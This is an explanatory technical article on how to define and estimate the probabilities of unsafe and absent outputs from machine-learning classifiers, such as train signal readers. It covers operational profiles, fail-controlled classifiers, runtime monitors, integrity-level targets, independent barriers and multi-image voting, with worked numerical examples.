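# Estimating how often a machine-learning classifier gives an unsafe output or no output in railway and vehicle systems

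## The possible outcomes of a classification in a safety-critical system

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, the software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images is a classifier. An engineer who wants to use a classifier in a safety-critical system, where a failure can injure or kill people, has to say how often it will fail and in which way. The two most important rates are how often the classifier gives a wrong output that lets the system do something dangerous and how often it gives no usable output.

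A classifier might sort images from a camera at the front of a train into red signals (stop) and green signals (proceed). If it classifies a red signal as green, the train may enter a stretch of track that another train occupies, which is a safety problem. If it classifies a green signal as red, the train brakes unnecessarily. This delays passengers and reduces the line's capacity but harms nobody, so it is an availability problem.

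Human drivers also pass red signals, for this and other reasons. Such events once made up a significant share of train accident risk in Britain, according to *Command, controlling and signalling*, a guide from the country's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). ORR cites estimates that the Train Protection and Warning System, which can brake a train automatically, has since removed around 85% of that risk on the main line. Reading a red signal as green therefore doesn't always lead to an accident, because other equipment may stop the train or the track ahead may be clear.

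### Classifiers, scores, test sets and the operational profile

To build a machine-learning classifier that tells red from green, developers use a learning algorithm instead of writing the rules themselves. The algorithm derives a mathematical model from a training dataset, a collection of examples whose correct class the developers already know. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, describes each example as a set of feature values, which for a camera image can be as simple as the brightness values of the pixels. The model can then assign a class to images that were not in the training dataset.

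For each input, most classifiers compute a number, called a score, for every class and output the class with the highest score. Developers often scale the scores to add up to one, so an image might get 0.91 for green and 0.09 for red, and the output is green. The chance that this output is right may be far from 91%. Neural networks, the main type of model used in image recognition, can give very high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a later and longer paper from the same group, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) treat this overconfidence as the main difficulty in deciding which outputs to trust.

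Developers test the classifier on a test set, which is a set of examples with known classes that they kept out of training. The share of these examples that it classifies correctly is its accuracy.

Test results predict a classifier's performance in service only if the test images resemble what the train will encounter there. A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it receives in service. For the signal classifier, this covers how often the train approaches red and green signals, and how often it does so at night, in snow, against a low sun or with dirt on the lens. A classifier with an excellent record on dry summer days may do badly on a mountain line in January, even with the same program.

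Assessors often narrow the profile to one slice of operation and limit their claim to it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car in a city, by day, on a dry road, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, running version 5.2 of its software. A similar slice may differ only in the speed range. The software version belongs in the description because retraining, or even changing a decision threshold, can alter the error rates.

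### The four outcomes

Each time the system needs a reading, the classifier's output is correct, unsafe, a safe-side error, or absent. An unsafe output is a wrong output that lets the system do something dangerous, while a safe-side error is a wrong output that only makes the system more cautious. The output is absent when nothing usable arrives in time.

| The signal shows | Output "red" | Output "green" | Nothing usable in time |
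|---|---|---|---|
| Red | correct output | unsafe output | absent output |
| Green | safe-side error | correct output | absent output |

An unsafe output from a classifier is the equivalent of a wrong-side failure, a term railway engineers used long before trains had classifiers. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, defines a wrong-side failure as something that "fails in an unsafe condition", so that an accident could follow.

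The machine-learning literature more often uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but which of these is the unsafe error depends on which class is counted as positive. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count "intervene" as positive, so a missed intervention, which is the unsafe error, is a false negative. If they had counted "allow" as positive, the same error would be a false positive. A safety engineer can learn little from a published false-negative rate without knowing which class was 'positive'.

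Which errors are on the safe side depends on the system around the classifier. This is easy to work out for two colours, but a classifier for speed-limit signs has many pairs of classes, and someone has to go through them. For example, misreading an 80 sign as a 50 slows the vehicle down, but the reverse error does not.

A safe-side error and an absent output can both stop the train, but the rest of the system can detect only the absent output. If the classifier reads a green signal as red, its output is the same as for a red signal read correctly, so the train waits and no alarm goes off. If the output is missing, the system can respond, for instance by trying the next camera image or asking the driver. For a car that has trouble with a road sign, Khokhar and colleagues suggest a check against GPS data or a handover to the driver.

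One missing reading also does not necessarily cause a stop. Railway components exchange messages in fixed cycles, and the system treats a component as faulty only after many cycles without a message. Anyone reporting a figure for absent outputs therefore has to state whether it is per image, per run of the classifier, or per approach to a signal. Salako and Muhammad count each run of the classifier as one observation, however many sensor samples it uses.

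### Why silence is better than a wrong answer

The preference for silence comes from older work on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between content failures, where the information delivered is wrong, timing failures, where it comes too early or too late, and silent failures, where nothing comes. It defines a system as fail-silent if, to an acceptable extent, the system fails only by being silent. Its broader term, fail-controlled, covers systems that fail only in ways described in their specification and only to an acceptable extent. A fail-controlled classifier combines a machine-learning classifier with mechanisms that withhold outputs suspected to be wrong.

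The main reason for the preference is that the receiver of a wrong output usually cannot tell that it is wrong. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes software that sorts patients by urgency from symptom reports in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. An early build fell back on keyword matching whenever no trained model was in place. In a test, the keyword matcher caught a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers removed it, reasoning that a dangerously wrong classifier is worse than none because nobody reassesses a patient whom the system has already sorted. Staff now get an error message with instructions to assess the patient themselves, and the software puts nothing in the queue. The evidence is thin, since the developers could not reproduce the exact rates and report only the direction, and none of their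 models has yet passed their own acceptance test. But the reasoning does not depend on the figures, and it applies equally to a driver who has stopped checking signals because a camera does it.

A missing output is harmless only if the system can reach a safe state, which the European Union Agency for Railways defines in its glossary entry *Safe state* as "a condition which continues to preserve safety". For a train this is often standstill, and engineers likewise design signalling equipment to prevent train movements when it fails. An aircraft in flight, however, cannot simply stop.

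Even on a railway, the safe state can lead to risk. According to ORR, when signalling equipment fails and trains stop, most railway organisations avoid leaving them standing for hours by switching to "degraded" working, a set of procedures that get traffic moving again while the equipment is out of order. These procedures have few engineering controls and depend on staff following the process and communicating well, so ORR wants railways to avoid degraded working as far as possible. A signal classifier that gives no output too often would presumably also push the railway into a riskier way of operating, even though each missing output is safe on its own.

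Availability is the share of the time, or of the demands, for which a system can do its job. Avižienis and colleagues define it as readiness for correct service, and define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have one without the other. For example, a classifier that never delivers an output never delivers an unsafe one, but it is useless. Khokhar and colleagues describe the ideal classifier as one that withholds all of its wrong outputs and none of its correct ones. Real classifiers deliver some wrong outputs and withhold some correct ones, so an assessor needs to know both how often a classifier gives an unsafe output and how often it gives none, measured at the same settings.

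### Where absent outputs come from

An ordinary classifier always outputs the class with the highest score, even if the image shows something outside its classes, such as a blank wall. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this a drawback wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Since at least 1970, researchers have studied classifiers that can withhold an output, but a developer who wants that behaviour still has to build it in.

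The usual way to let a classifier give no output is to add a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, internal signals or outputs while the system is in service and can withhold an output. Hendrickx and colleagues give two grounds for withholding. The first is ambiguity, when the model cannot distinguish between classes for a given input, such as an image of a distant signal in fog. More training data may not help, because the image may not contain the necessary information. The second is novelty, when the input differs too much from the training examples for the model's output to be reliable, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the railway has installed a type of signal that was not in the training data.

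A monitor can fail by letting a wrong output through or by withholding a correct one. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same two faults in failure detectors generally, calling them unsignalled failures and false alarms. Some of the missing outputs are therefore dangerous errors that the monitor caught, and the rest are correct outputs that the train could have used.

Outputs can also come too late. A reading that arrives after the train should have started to brake is no more useful than no reading. Khokhar and colleagues therefore count a late result as a rejection, their word for an absent output (the group's earlier paper says "omission"). They describe a watchdog timer, a simple device that measures how long the classifier takes and raises an alert if the time is abnormal. An unusually fast answer can also be a sign of a problem.

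Finally, an output may never reach the brake controller because the camera loses power, the computer crashes, or a message is lost. These faults may be unrelated to how difficult the image was to classify. Testing the classifier on stored images will not reveal them, and it will reveal late outputs only if the test runs on the computer that the train will carry. An assessor who estimates the rate of absent outputs from the monitor's record alone will therefore underestimate it.

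### Why accuracy answers neither question

Developers most often quote accuracy, which is a poor guide to both rates. Two classifiers that each read 9,990 of 10,000 signals correctly have the same accuracy, 99.9%, even if one mistakes ten red signals for green, risking a collision each time, while the other mistakes ten green signals for red, causing ten needless stops.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of signals in the test set. If 95 of every 100 signals are green when the train approaches, a program that always outputs "green" is 95% accurate, even though it gets every red signal wrong.

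Accuracy is even less suitable when outputs can be absent, because it has no obvious way to count them. If developers leave them out, a classifier that withholds 9,000 of 10,000 readings and gets the other 1,000 right scores 100%, even though the train would hardly move. If they count absent outputs as incorrect, a monitor that only withholds outputs can never raise the accuracy, because withholding a correct reading lowers it and blocking a red signal read as green leaves it unchanged. Developers who ranked designs this way would reject every such monitor, including one that removed nearly all the danger.

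Records from service lose information in the same way. Salako and Muhammad use an invented log of 50,000 classifications with two needless interventions, two missed ones and 49,996 correct answers. If the log held only the total number of failures, it would show four, and anywhere from none to all four could be dangerous.

They also show that the missing detail can mislead an assessor who cares only about the total error rate. They calculated how much failure-free operation would restore 95% confidence in a required accuracy after a single failure. In one case, with about 9 × 10¹¹ faultless classifications before the failure, roughly 10¹³ more were needed when the analysis took the type of failure into account. When the analysis included only the fact that some failure had occurred, the result was about a thousandth of that. All the analyses used the most pessimistic assumptions that the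 assessor's prior knowledge allowed, so the smaller number wrongly appears cautious. The reliability targets in the example are illustrative, and the factor of a thousand is not a general rule. But recording what the signal showed along with what the classifier delivered, if anything, would supply the missing detail and takes little effort compared with the extra testing.

Unsafe outputs are harder to record than missing ones. A system can log each time it gives no output, but an unsafe output is discovered only if someone or something establishes what the signal really showed. Conventional railway signalling has the same problem. ORR warns that some wrong-side failures may go unnoticed when detection relies on human observation, and that the data may then be incomplete or skewed.

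## Defining the two probabilities

For an input x, u(x) is the probability that the classifier delivers an unsafe output, and a(x) is the probability that no usable output arrives in time. The remaining probability, 1 − u(x) − a(x), covers correct outputs and safe-side errors. If x is a red signal in thick fog, u(x) might be 0.01 and a(x) might be 0.3, which leaves 0.69 for a correct reading. For a green signal, u(x) is always 0, because reading it as red is a safe-side error.

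U and A are the averages of u(x) and a(x) over the operational profile. To calculate them, multiply the value for each input by Q(x), the share of that input in service, and add up the results:

U = Σ Q(x) u(x)

A = Σ Q(x) a(x)

For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Here is an invented profile with only three kinds of input:

| Situation | Q(x) | u(x) | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
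| Red signal in fog | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Red signal in clear air | 0.18 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Green signal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 |

This gives a U of about 0.00022, or roughly 2 unsafe outputs per 10,000 signals, and an A of about 0.024. Red signals in fog make up 2% of the profile but account for more than 90% of U.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) define their main measure in the same way, except that they count every wrong output, not just unsafe ones. They tried it on an artificial dataset of points on a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall into it gave 0.49%. Both calculations used the same classifier, so the whole difference comes from the operational profile.

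### Two meanings of "per input"

Engineers use "error probability per input" to mean either the average over all inputs, as in U, or the probability for one particular input, as in u(x). Both meanings appear in the documents for a student contest on telling red points from green ones. In the flyer, Siemens Mobility (2021) asked for "the probability value of the system's decision for each data point", which is a figure for one input. In the full description, Siemens asked for an upper limit on the probability that the classifier gets the next random point wrong, which is an average.

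A regulator deciding whether to approve a train needs U, because the train will run in all the conditions the profile covers. A runtime monitor needs an estimate of u(x), because it must deliver or withhold the reading of the signal ahead. In the invented profile, U is about 2 in 10,000, but u(x) is 1 in 100 for a train approaching a red signal in fog.

### Where the probability comes from

A trained neural network is normally deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. For one exact image, u(x) is therefore either 0 or 1, and it may seem odd to call it a probability.

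Conventional software raises the same question. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that fails once on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody can predict which inputs will come next. A program's failure probability is the probability that the next input is one on which it fails. A classifier can therefore have a U of 0.002 even though u(x) is 0 or 1 for every image. This means that the classifier gives an unsafe output on 0.2% of the images in service, weighted by how often they occur.

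The value of u(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if some uncertainty remains once x is known. Usually this is because x stands for a class of situations rather than one image. For example, "a red signal 200 metres ahead in fog" covers a huge number of possible images, and the classifier reads only some of them correctly. In this case u(x) is the share of unsafe outputs within the class. The cells that Dong and colleagues used are very small classes of this kind.

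Sensor noise has a similar effect. Two photographs of an unchanged scene differ slightly in their pixel values, and the difference can change the classifier's output if the classifier is close to undecided. For a scene x, u(x) is the probability that the noise produces an image for which the classifier gives an unsafe output.

The remaining source is the assessor's ignorance. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world. How a coin will land is aleatory because nobody can predict it, while whether the coin is fair is an epistemic question that many tosses will gradually answer. For a stored image the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, because the assessor can run the classifier and look up what the signal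 showed. On a moving train nobody can look up the signal's true colour in time, so the system has to work with a probability.

More testing makes the assessor's estimate of u(x) more precise, but it does not reduce the share of foggy images that the classifier gets wrong.

Defining u(x) for a class of situations also requires choosing the class. A train's approach to a particular signal at dusk in light rain belongs to the classes of approaches at dusk, approaches in rain, and approaches to that signal. The classifier may have a different error rate in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next 12 months. The probability depends on which of Sam's characteristics one uses to find comparable people.

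*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem. It attributes the difficulty to theories that claim each event has a unique true probability, and instead treats probabilities as a model's predictions. Even if that is right, an engineer still has to choose a class. A broad class can hide the dangerous situations, as U does in the invented profile, while a narrow one may contain too few test images for a usable estimate. A value of u(x) is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor also states the class.

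### The difficulty function

In the 1980s, software reliability researchers introduced a function much like u(x). They were studying redundant software, where several teams independently write a program for the same task and the system compares the results. Designers hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define a score function v(x), which is 1 if a particular program fails on input x and 0 if it does not. The program's failure probability is the average of v(x) over the inputs in service. For a deterministic classifier, this corresponds to U if "failure" means an unsafe output. They then consider all the programs that programmers might write for the task and define θ(x) as the proportion that fail on x. Later researchers call θ(x) the difficulty function, because a high value means most teams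 would get that input wrong.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of use, and all four programs handle it correctly. Two of the programs fail on another input, which makes up 0.4% of use. Teams write one of these two programs 60% of the time, so θ(x) for this input is 0.6. Averaged over all five inputs, the failure probability of a randomly chosen program is 0.0058.

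If two such programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be 0.0058 × 0.0058, or about 0.00003. The correct figure in the example is 0.0037, about a hundred times higher, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independently written programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in practice.

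Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. Inputs that are difficult with one method may be easy with another. In theory, the programs can fail together less often than if they failed independently. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies this extended model to image classifiers. Programs written by language models also have correlated failures, according to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026).

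The function u(x) describes one finished classifier, while θ(x) describes a way of making classifiers. For one exact image, θ(x) can be 0.6 even though each classifier either always classifies the image correctly or never does. Someone who knows how the developers will train a network, but has not yet seen the result, could reasonably use θ(x) as a first guess at u(x).

θ(x) is hard to estimate in practice because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, it would take many independently developed programs, all run on the same input. The function is more useful as a warning against assuming that classifiers fail independently. For example, if a train has two cameras with a separate classifier for each, fog makes the signal hard to read for both. If each classifier has a U of 0.001, both probably give an unsafe output together much more often than the once in a million signals that independence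 would imply.

### Delivered and withheld outputs

A mechanism that withholds suspect outputs lowers U and raises A. Khokhar and colleagues show this relationship in a table for fail-controlled classifiers. The classifier on its own is correct with probability α (its accuracy) and wrong with probability ε = 1 − α. The added mechanisms then deliver or withhold each output.

| | Classifier correct | Classifier wrong | Sum |
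|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | αw | εw | 1 − φ |
| Withheld | φc | φm | φ |
| Sum | α | ε | 1 |

Every entry is a share of all inputs, and the rows and columns add up:

- α = αw + φc
- ε = εw + φm
- φ = φc + φm

A reader can often use these identities to calculate figures that a publication leaves out. Suppose a developer reports that the classifier alone has an accuracy of 95%, and that with the monitor, the system delivers a correct output for 92% of inputs and withholds its output for 6%. The monitor then withholds correct outputs for 3% of inputs (95 − 92) and wrong outputs for another 3% (6 − 3). Since the classifier is wrong for 5% of inputs, the system delivers a wrong output for 2% (5 − 3).

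Khokhar and colleagues use two ratios to judge such a system. The first, called the ε drop, is φm/ε, the share of errors that the mechanisms withhold. In the example it is 3/5, or 60%. The second is φm/φ, the share of withheld outputs that were wrong, which is 3/6, or 50%. They advise developers to concentrate on the ε drop while making sure that the second ratio is high enough. The second ratio matters because a system that withheld every output would have an ε drop of 100%.

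The table leaves out some cases in which the classifier gives no output. If the camera loses power, for example, there is no output to count as correct or wrong, so the case doesn't fit in either column. A is then φ plus the share of inputs whose output was lost in this way.

A more serious limitation is that ε, like accuracy, does not distinguish unsafe errors from safe-side ones. To get U from the table, an assessor has to split the column for errors in two:

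| | Correct | Safe-side error | Unsafe error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | αw | S | U | 1 − φ |
| Withheld | φc | φs | φu | φ |
| Sum | α | εs | εu | 1 |

S is the probability that the system delivers a safe-side error. The old entries are now the sums εw = S + U and φm = φs + φu. If there is no monitor and no output is late or lost, φ is 0 and U equals εu.

### An example with 10,000 signals

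Suppose a classifier without a monitor reads 10,000 signals in a test that matches the operational profile. It reads 9,900 correctly, makes 80 safe-side errors and gives 20 unsafe outputs. Nothing arrives late or gets lost. Taking the observed shares as the probabilities, and leaving aside how far chance may have affected them, the results are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, α | 9,900 / 10,000 | 0.99 |
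| All errors, ε | 100 / 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Safe-side errors, S | 80 / 10,000 | 0.008 |
| Unsafe outputs, U | 20 / 10,000 | 0.002 |
| Absent outputs, A | 0 / 10,000 | 0 |

All 20 unsafe outputs necessarily occurred at red signals. If 1,000 of the 10,000 signals were red, the classifier misread 20 out of 1,000, or 2% of them. The probability of an unsafe output is therefore 0.002 per signal but 0.02 per red signal. Both figures are correct, and the first is the second multiplied by the share of red signals:

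U = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

On a busier line, where 30% of the signals are red when the train approaches, U would be 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is three times as high even though the classifier is no worse at reading red signals. The figure per red signal is easier to transfer from one line to another, as long as the red signals on both lines are about equally hard to read. The figure per signal is simpler to use for someone who knows only how many signals the train passes in an hour. Someone who sees "0.2%" or "2%" without being told which figure it is could be wrong by a factor of ten.

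### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to count all errors as unsafe. In the example, this gives 0.01 instead of 0.002, five times the correct value. This can lead developers to pick the more dangerous of two classifiers, even though it seems cautious. A second classifier that makes 10 safe-side errors and gives 40 unsafe outputs has half as many errors as the first, but its U is twice as high. The ε drop can mislead in the same way, since a monitor could withhold all 80 safe-side errors and achieve an ε drop of 80% without changing U.

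Another mistake is to exclude cases with no output from the denominator. If a different system approaches 10,000 signals, gives no output for 4,000 and gives 6 unsafe outputs for the other 6,000, U is 6/10,000, or 0.0006. Dividing by only the delivered outputs gives 6/6,000, or 0.001. This figure shows how far to trust a delivered output, but multiplying it by the total number of signals predicts 10 unsafe outputs instead of 6.

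*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) discusses the same two quantities for errors in general. The error rate among delivered outputs is the "selective risk", and the probability that an output is both delivered and wrong is the "generalized risk". The generalized risk equals the selective risk multiplied by the share of outputs delivered, here 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006.

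The two can move in different directions. If the system above withheld another 3,000 outputs, all correct, the rate among delivered outputs would double to 0.002, while U would stay at 0.0006. A rise in the rate among delivered outputs means that the monitor is withholding the wrong outputs, not that the system has become more dangerous, because withholding more outputs can never raise U.

Assessors also sometimes mix rates per image with rates per signal. Suppose the camera takes 50 images during each approach to a red signal, and each image has a probability of 0.0001 of producing an unsafe output. If a single "green" is enough to let the train proceed, the probability per red signal can be anywhere from 0.0001 to about 0.005. It is 0.0001 if an approach always has either 50 errors or none, and about 0.005 if an approach almost never has more than one, as happens when the errors are independent.

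For absent outputs, the effect goes the other way. If each image has a probability of 0.1 of giving no output, and one usable reading per approach is enough, the system has no reading only when all 50 outputs are missing. If the failures are independent, this would practically never happen. If dirt on the lens affects the whole approach, the probability could be as high as 0.1.

Successive images from a moving train are not independent, since they show almost the same scene through the same lens. Dong and colleagues assume that successive inputs are independent, so their measure does not apply directly to a stream of images. Littlewood and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole sequence of sensor readings as one input, which they call a demand. For a signal classifier, a demand would be one complete approach to a signal. The assessor can then count the approaches that ended with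 an unsafe reading or with none, without assuming anything about how errors in neighbouring images are related. However, 10,000 approaches take far longer to collect than 10,000 images.

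## Deriving limits from system safety and availability requirements

The acceptable values of U and A depend on the system that uses the classifier. One unsafe reading per million signals may be good enough or far too many, depending on how many signals the train passes, what else could stop it after a misreading, and how much risk the railway is allowed to take. Engineers therefore start with a requirement for the whole train and derive the classifier's limits from it.

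### Integrity levels and tolerable hazard rates

European railways follow two standards here. EN 50126 sets out how to specify and demonstrate reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling. Engineers first list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, such as a train running past a red signal. For each hazard they set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate per hour at which it may occur. They then work out how often each function, such as reading signals, may fail dangerously. This rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL):

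| Level | Tolerable rate per hour and function |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Basic integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more |

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, equate SIL 4 with one failure every 100,000 years. This is close to the strict end of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. The other end, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is one in about 11,400 years. They report that on the Copenhagen Metro, controlling speed profiles is a SIL 4 function and door management is SIL 3.

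The rates apply to random failures, such as a memory chip that breaks. Conventional software does not wear out, so the standards prescribe development methods for it instead of a failure rate. These methods become stricter as the level rises.

An EU regulation on risk assessment provides starting values for the most serious hazards. A technical failure that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If the accident would affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, applied these values to driverless trains for Europe's Rail, an EU research programme. Their final limits include 10⁻⁹ per hour for starting to open the doors, 10⁻⁶ for sounding the horn and 10⁻⁵ for monitoring the fire alarm. They did not cover perception, which would include a signal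 classifier, because the programme had assigned it to another group.

### From an hourly rate to a limit per red signal

Suppose a train passes 10 signals an hour and one in five is red. The railway tolerates 10⁻⁸ unsafe readings per hour, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The train meets two red signals an hour, so the limit is:

10⁻⁸ per hour / 2 red signals per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per red signal

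Averaged over all signals, U may be at most 10⁻⁹.

A limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ allows one unsafe reading per 200 million red signals. A single train would need to run continuously for about 11,400 years to encounter that many red signals. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each in service for 5,000 hours a year, would encounter them in 20 years.

This calculation allocates the whole tolerable rate to the classifier, but a train can also run past a red signal because its brakes fail or because it responds to the signal for a neighbouring track. If the engineers reserve half of the rate for such causes, the classifier's limit falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. On a line with six red signals an hour instead of two, the limit would be a third as high.

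People sometimes compare a figure per classification with a figure per hour without converting. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, for example, write that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, which "falls short" of the tolerable hazard rates. Their conclusion is right for a classifier working alone, even though the units differ. At 99% accuracy, the train in the example would misread one signal every 10 hours. If a fifth of those errors were unsafe, the rate would be 0.02 per hour, two million times the tolerable rate. If a classifier produced 20 outputs a second and each counted as a separate decision, skipping the conversion would understate the hourly rate by a factor of 72,000.

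### Relaxing the limit with an independent barrier

A misread signal leads to the hazard only if nothing else stops the train. Suppose the train also has a separate protection system that brakes at red signals and fails to do so once in 1,000 times. The train then runs past a red signal only if both fail, and the classifier's limit rises to:

5 × 10⁻⁹ / 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per red signal

This is one unsafe reading in 200,000 red signals instead of one in 200 million.

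The figure of 0.001 has to be the probability that the barrier fails at a red signal the classifier misreads, which may be higher than its failure rate over all red signals. If the classifier and the barrier share a power supply or a position sensor, for instance, the barrier might fail at one in 50 of the misread signals. The limit would then be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, 20 times stricter.

Foreste and Viacava give credit only for barriers that are fully independent of the automated driving functions. These can be other technical systems, people or physical circumstances. For example, a train whose holding brake has not engaged will roll away only if the track slopes. For a technical barrier, they calculate the credit from its failure rate and the interval between inspections, because an unnoticed failure leaves no protection until someone finds it. A device that fails once in 100,000 hours and is inspected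 every 200 hours is out of action for 0.1% of the time on average, which would justify the 0.001 above. The credit for a human barrier depends on the task, the working conditions and stress.

Some existing barriers depend on a driver. Under current European rules, a passenger alarm triggers the brakes after 10 seconds unless the driver acknowledges it. Foreste and Viacava point out that a driverless train has nobody in the cab to acknowledge the alarm, and that an automatic stop could be dangerous in a tunnel or during a fire. They list the alarm as an open point.

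Anyone claiming a barrier for a signal classifier therefore has to show that the barrier acts in time, that staff test it often enough, and that it works without the driver. They also have to show that it shares no equipment or data with the classifier and that the same conditions would not make both fail. A second camera would not meet this last requirement, because fog could block its view as well as the classifier's.

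### What the road-vehicle standards provide

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has its own scale of integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. It sets target rates for random hardware failures, with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, but none for software. A camera and its computer can work as designed while the neural network fails to detect a pedestrian. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 was not meant to cover such performance limitations.

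ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's intended function is inadequate for the situation. It requires developers to set acceptance criteria and validation targets but lets them choose the values. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Thomas and Conrad (2025) write in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that it adds the risks from AI elements' insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. None of the three standards gives a permitted error probability per classification.

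Car developers therefore have to derive the figure themselves, and published examples offer little help. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reviewed automotive work on validation targets for pedestrian detection and found limited explanation of how the values follow from safety objectives. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a proposed quantitative risk norm for automated driving, meant to fill gaps in existing risk assessment methods. The division used for the train also works for a car, but the number of dangerous situations per hour is harder to establish because no timetable or track plan determines it.

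### A limit on absent outputs

The limit on A usually comes from the delay that the operator will accept. Suppose the operator of the same train tolerates an average of one minute of delay per 100 hours from needless stops, and each stop costs five minutes. The train may then make one such stop every 500 hours, or 0.002 per hour. Missing readings at red signals cause no extra delay, since the train has to stop there anyway, so only the eight green signals per hour count:

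0.002 / 8 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per green signal

Safe-side errors use up part of this allowance because they also cause needless stops. If the classifier reads green as red at 1 in 10,000 green signals, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ remains for absent outputs. If outputs are absent equally often at red and green signals, A has the same limit. That limit is 150,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ on U, so a monitor can withhold many correct readings for each unsafe one it catches.

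Safety can also impose a limit on A. Foreste and Viacava examine what happens when a function's output is missing, late or incorrect. For monitoring the fire alarm, a missing output is itself dangerous. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for driverless trains.

The degraded working that follows a stop may be unsafe even where the stop itself is safe. If one in 100,000 needless stops led to a hazardous mistake by staff, 0.002 stops per hour would produce 2 × 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour. That is twice the rate the railway in the example tolerates for misread signals. The operator would have to halve the number of stops, even though passengers would have accepted the delay.

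### Decisions over several images

The limits so far apply to a whole approach to a signal, during which the camera takes many images. A common way to combine them is a K-of-M vote, in which the system accepts a reading only if at least K of M images agree on it. If each image gives that reading with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the system accepts it is:

P = Σ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M − i), summed over i from K to M

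Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of M.

Suppose the classifier reads 1% of images of red signals as green. It gives no output for 5% of images of green signals and reads the rest correctly. With five images per approach and independent errors, the choice of K has these effects:

| "Green" readings required | Red signal accepted as green | Green signal not accepted |
|---|---|---|
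| 1 of 5 | 0.049 | 0.0000003 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0012 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.23 |

A stricter vote makes unsafe decisions rarer and missing decisions more common. The improvement depends on errors being independent between images. If all five images of an approach succeed or fail together, the vote has no effect, so for any value of K the system accepts 1% of red signals as green and fails to accept 5% of green ones.

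The same problem affects rules about missing outputs. A train control system might tolerate a few cycles without an output and force the safe state after five in a row. If the classifier gives no output on 5% of frames and these failures are independent, the probability that it gives none on five particular consecutive frames is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the frames fail together, the probability can be as high as 5%. With moderate dependence, where a frame with no output has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.05 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.3%, which is 10,000 times the independent figure.

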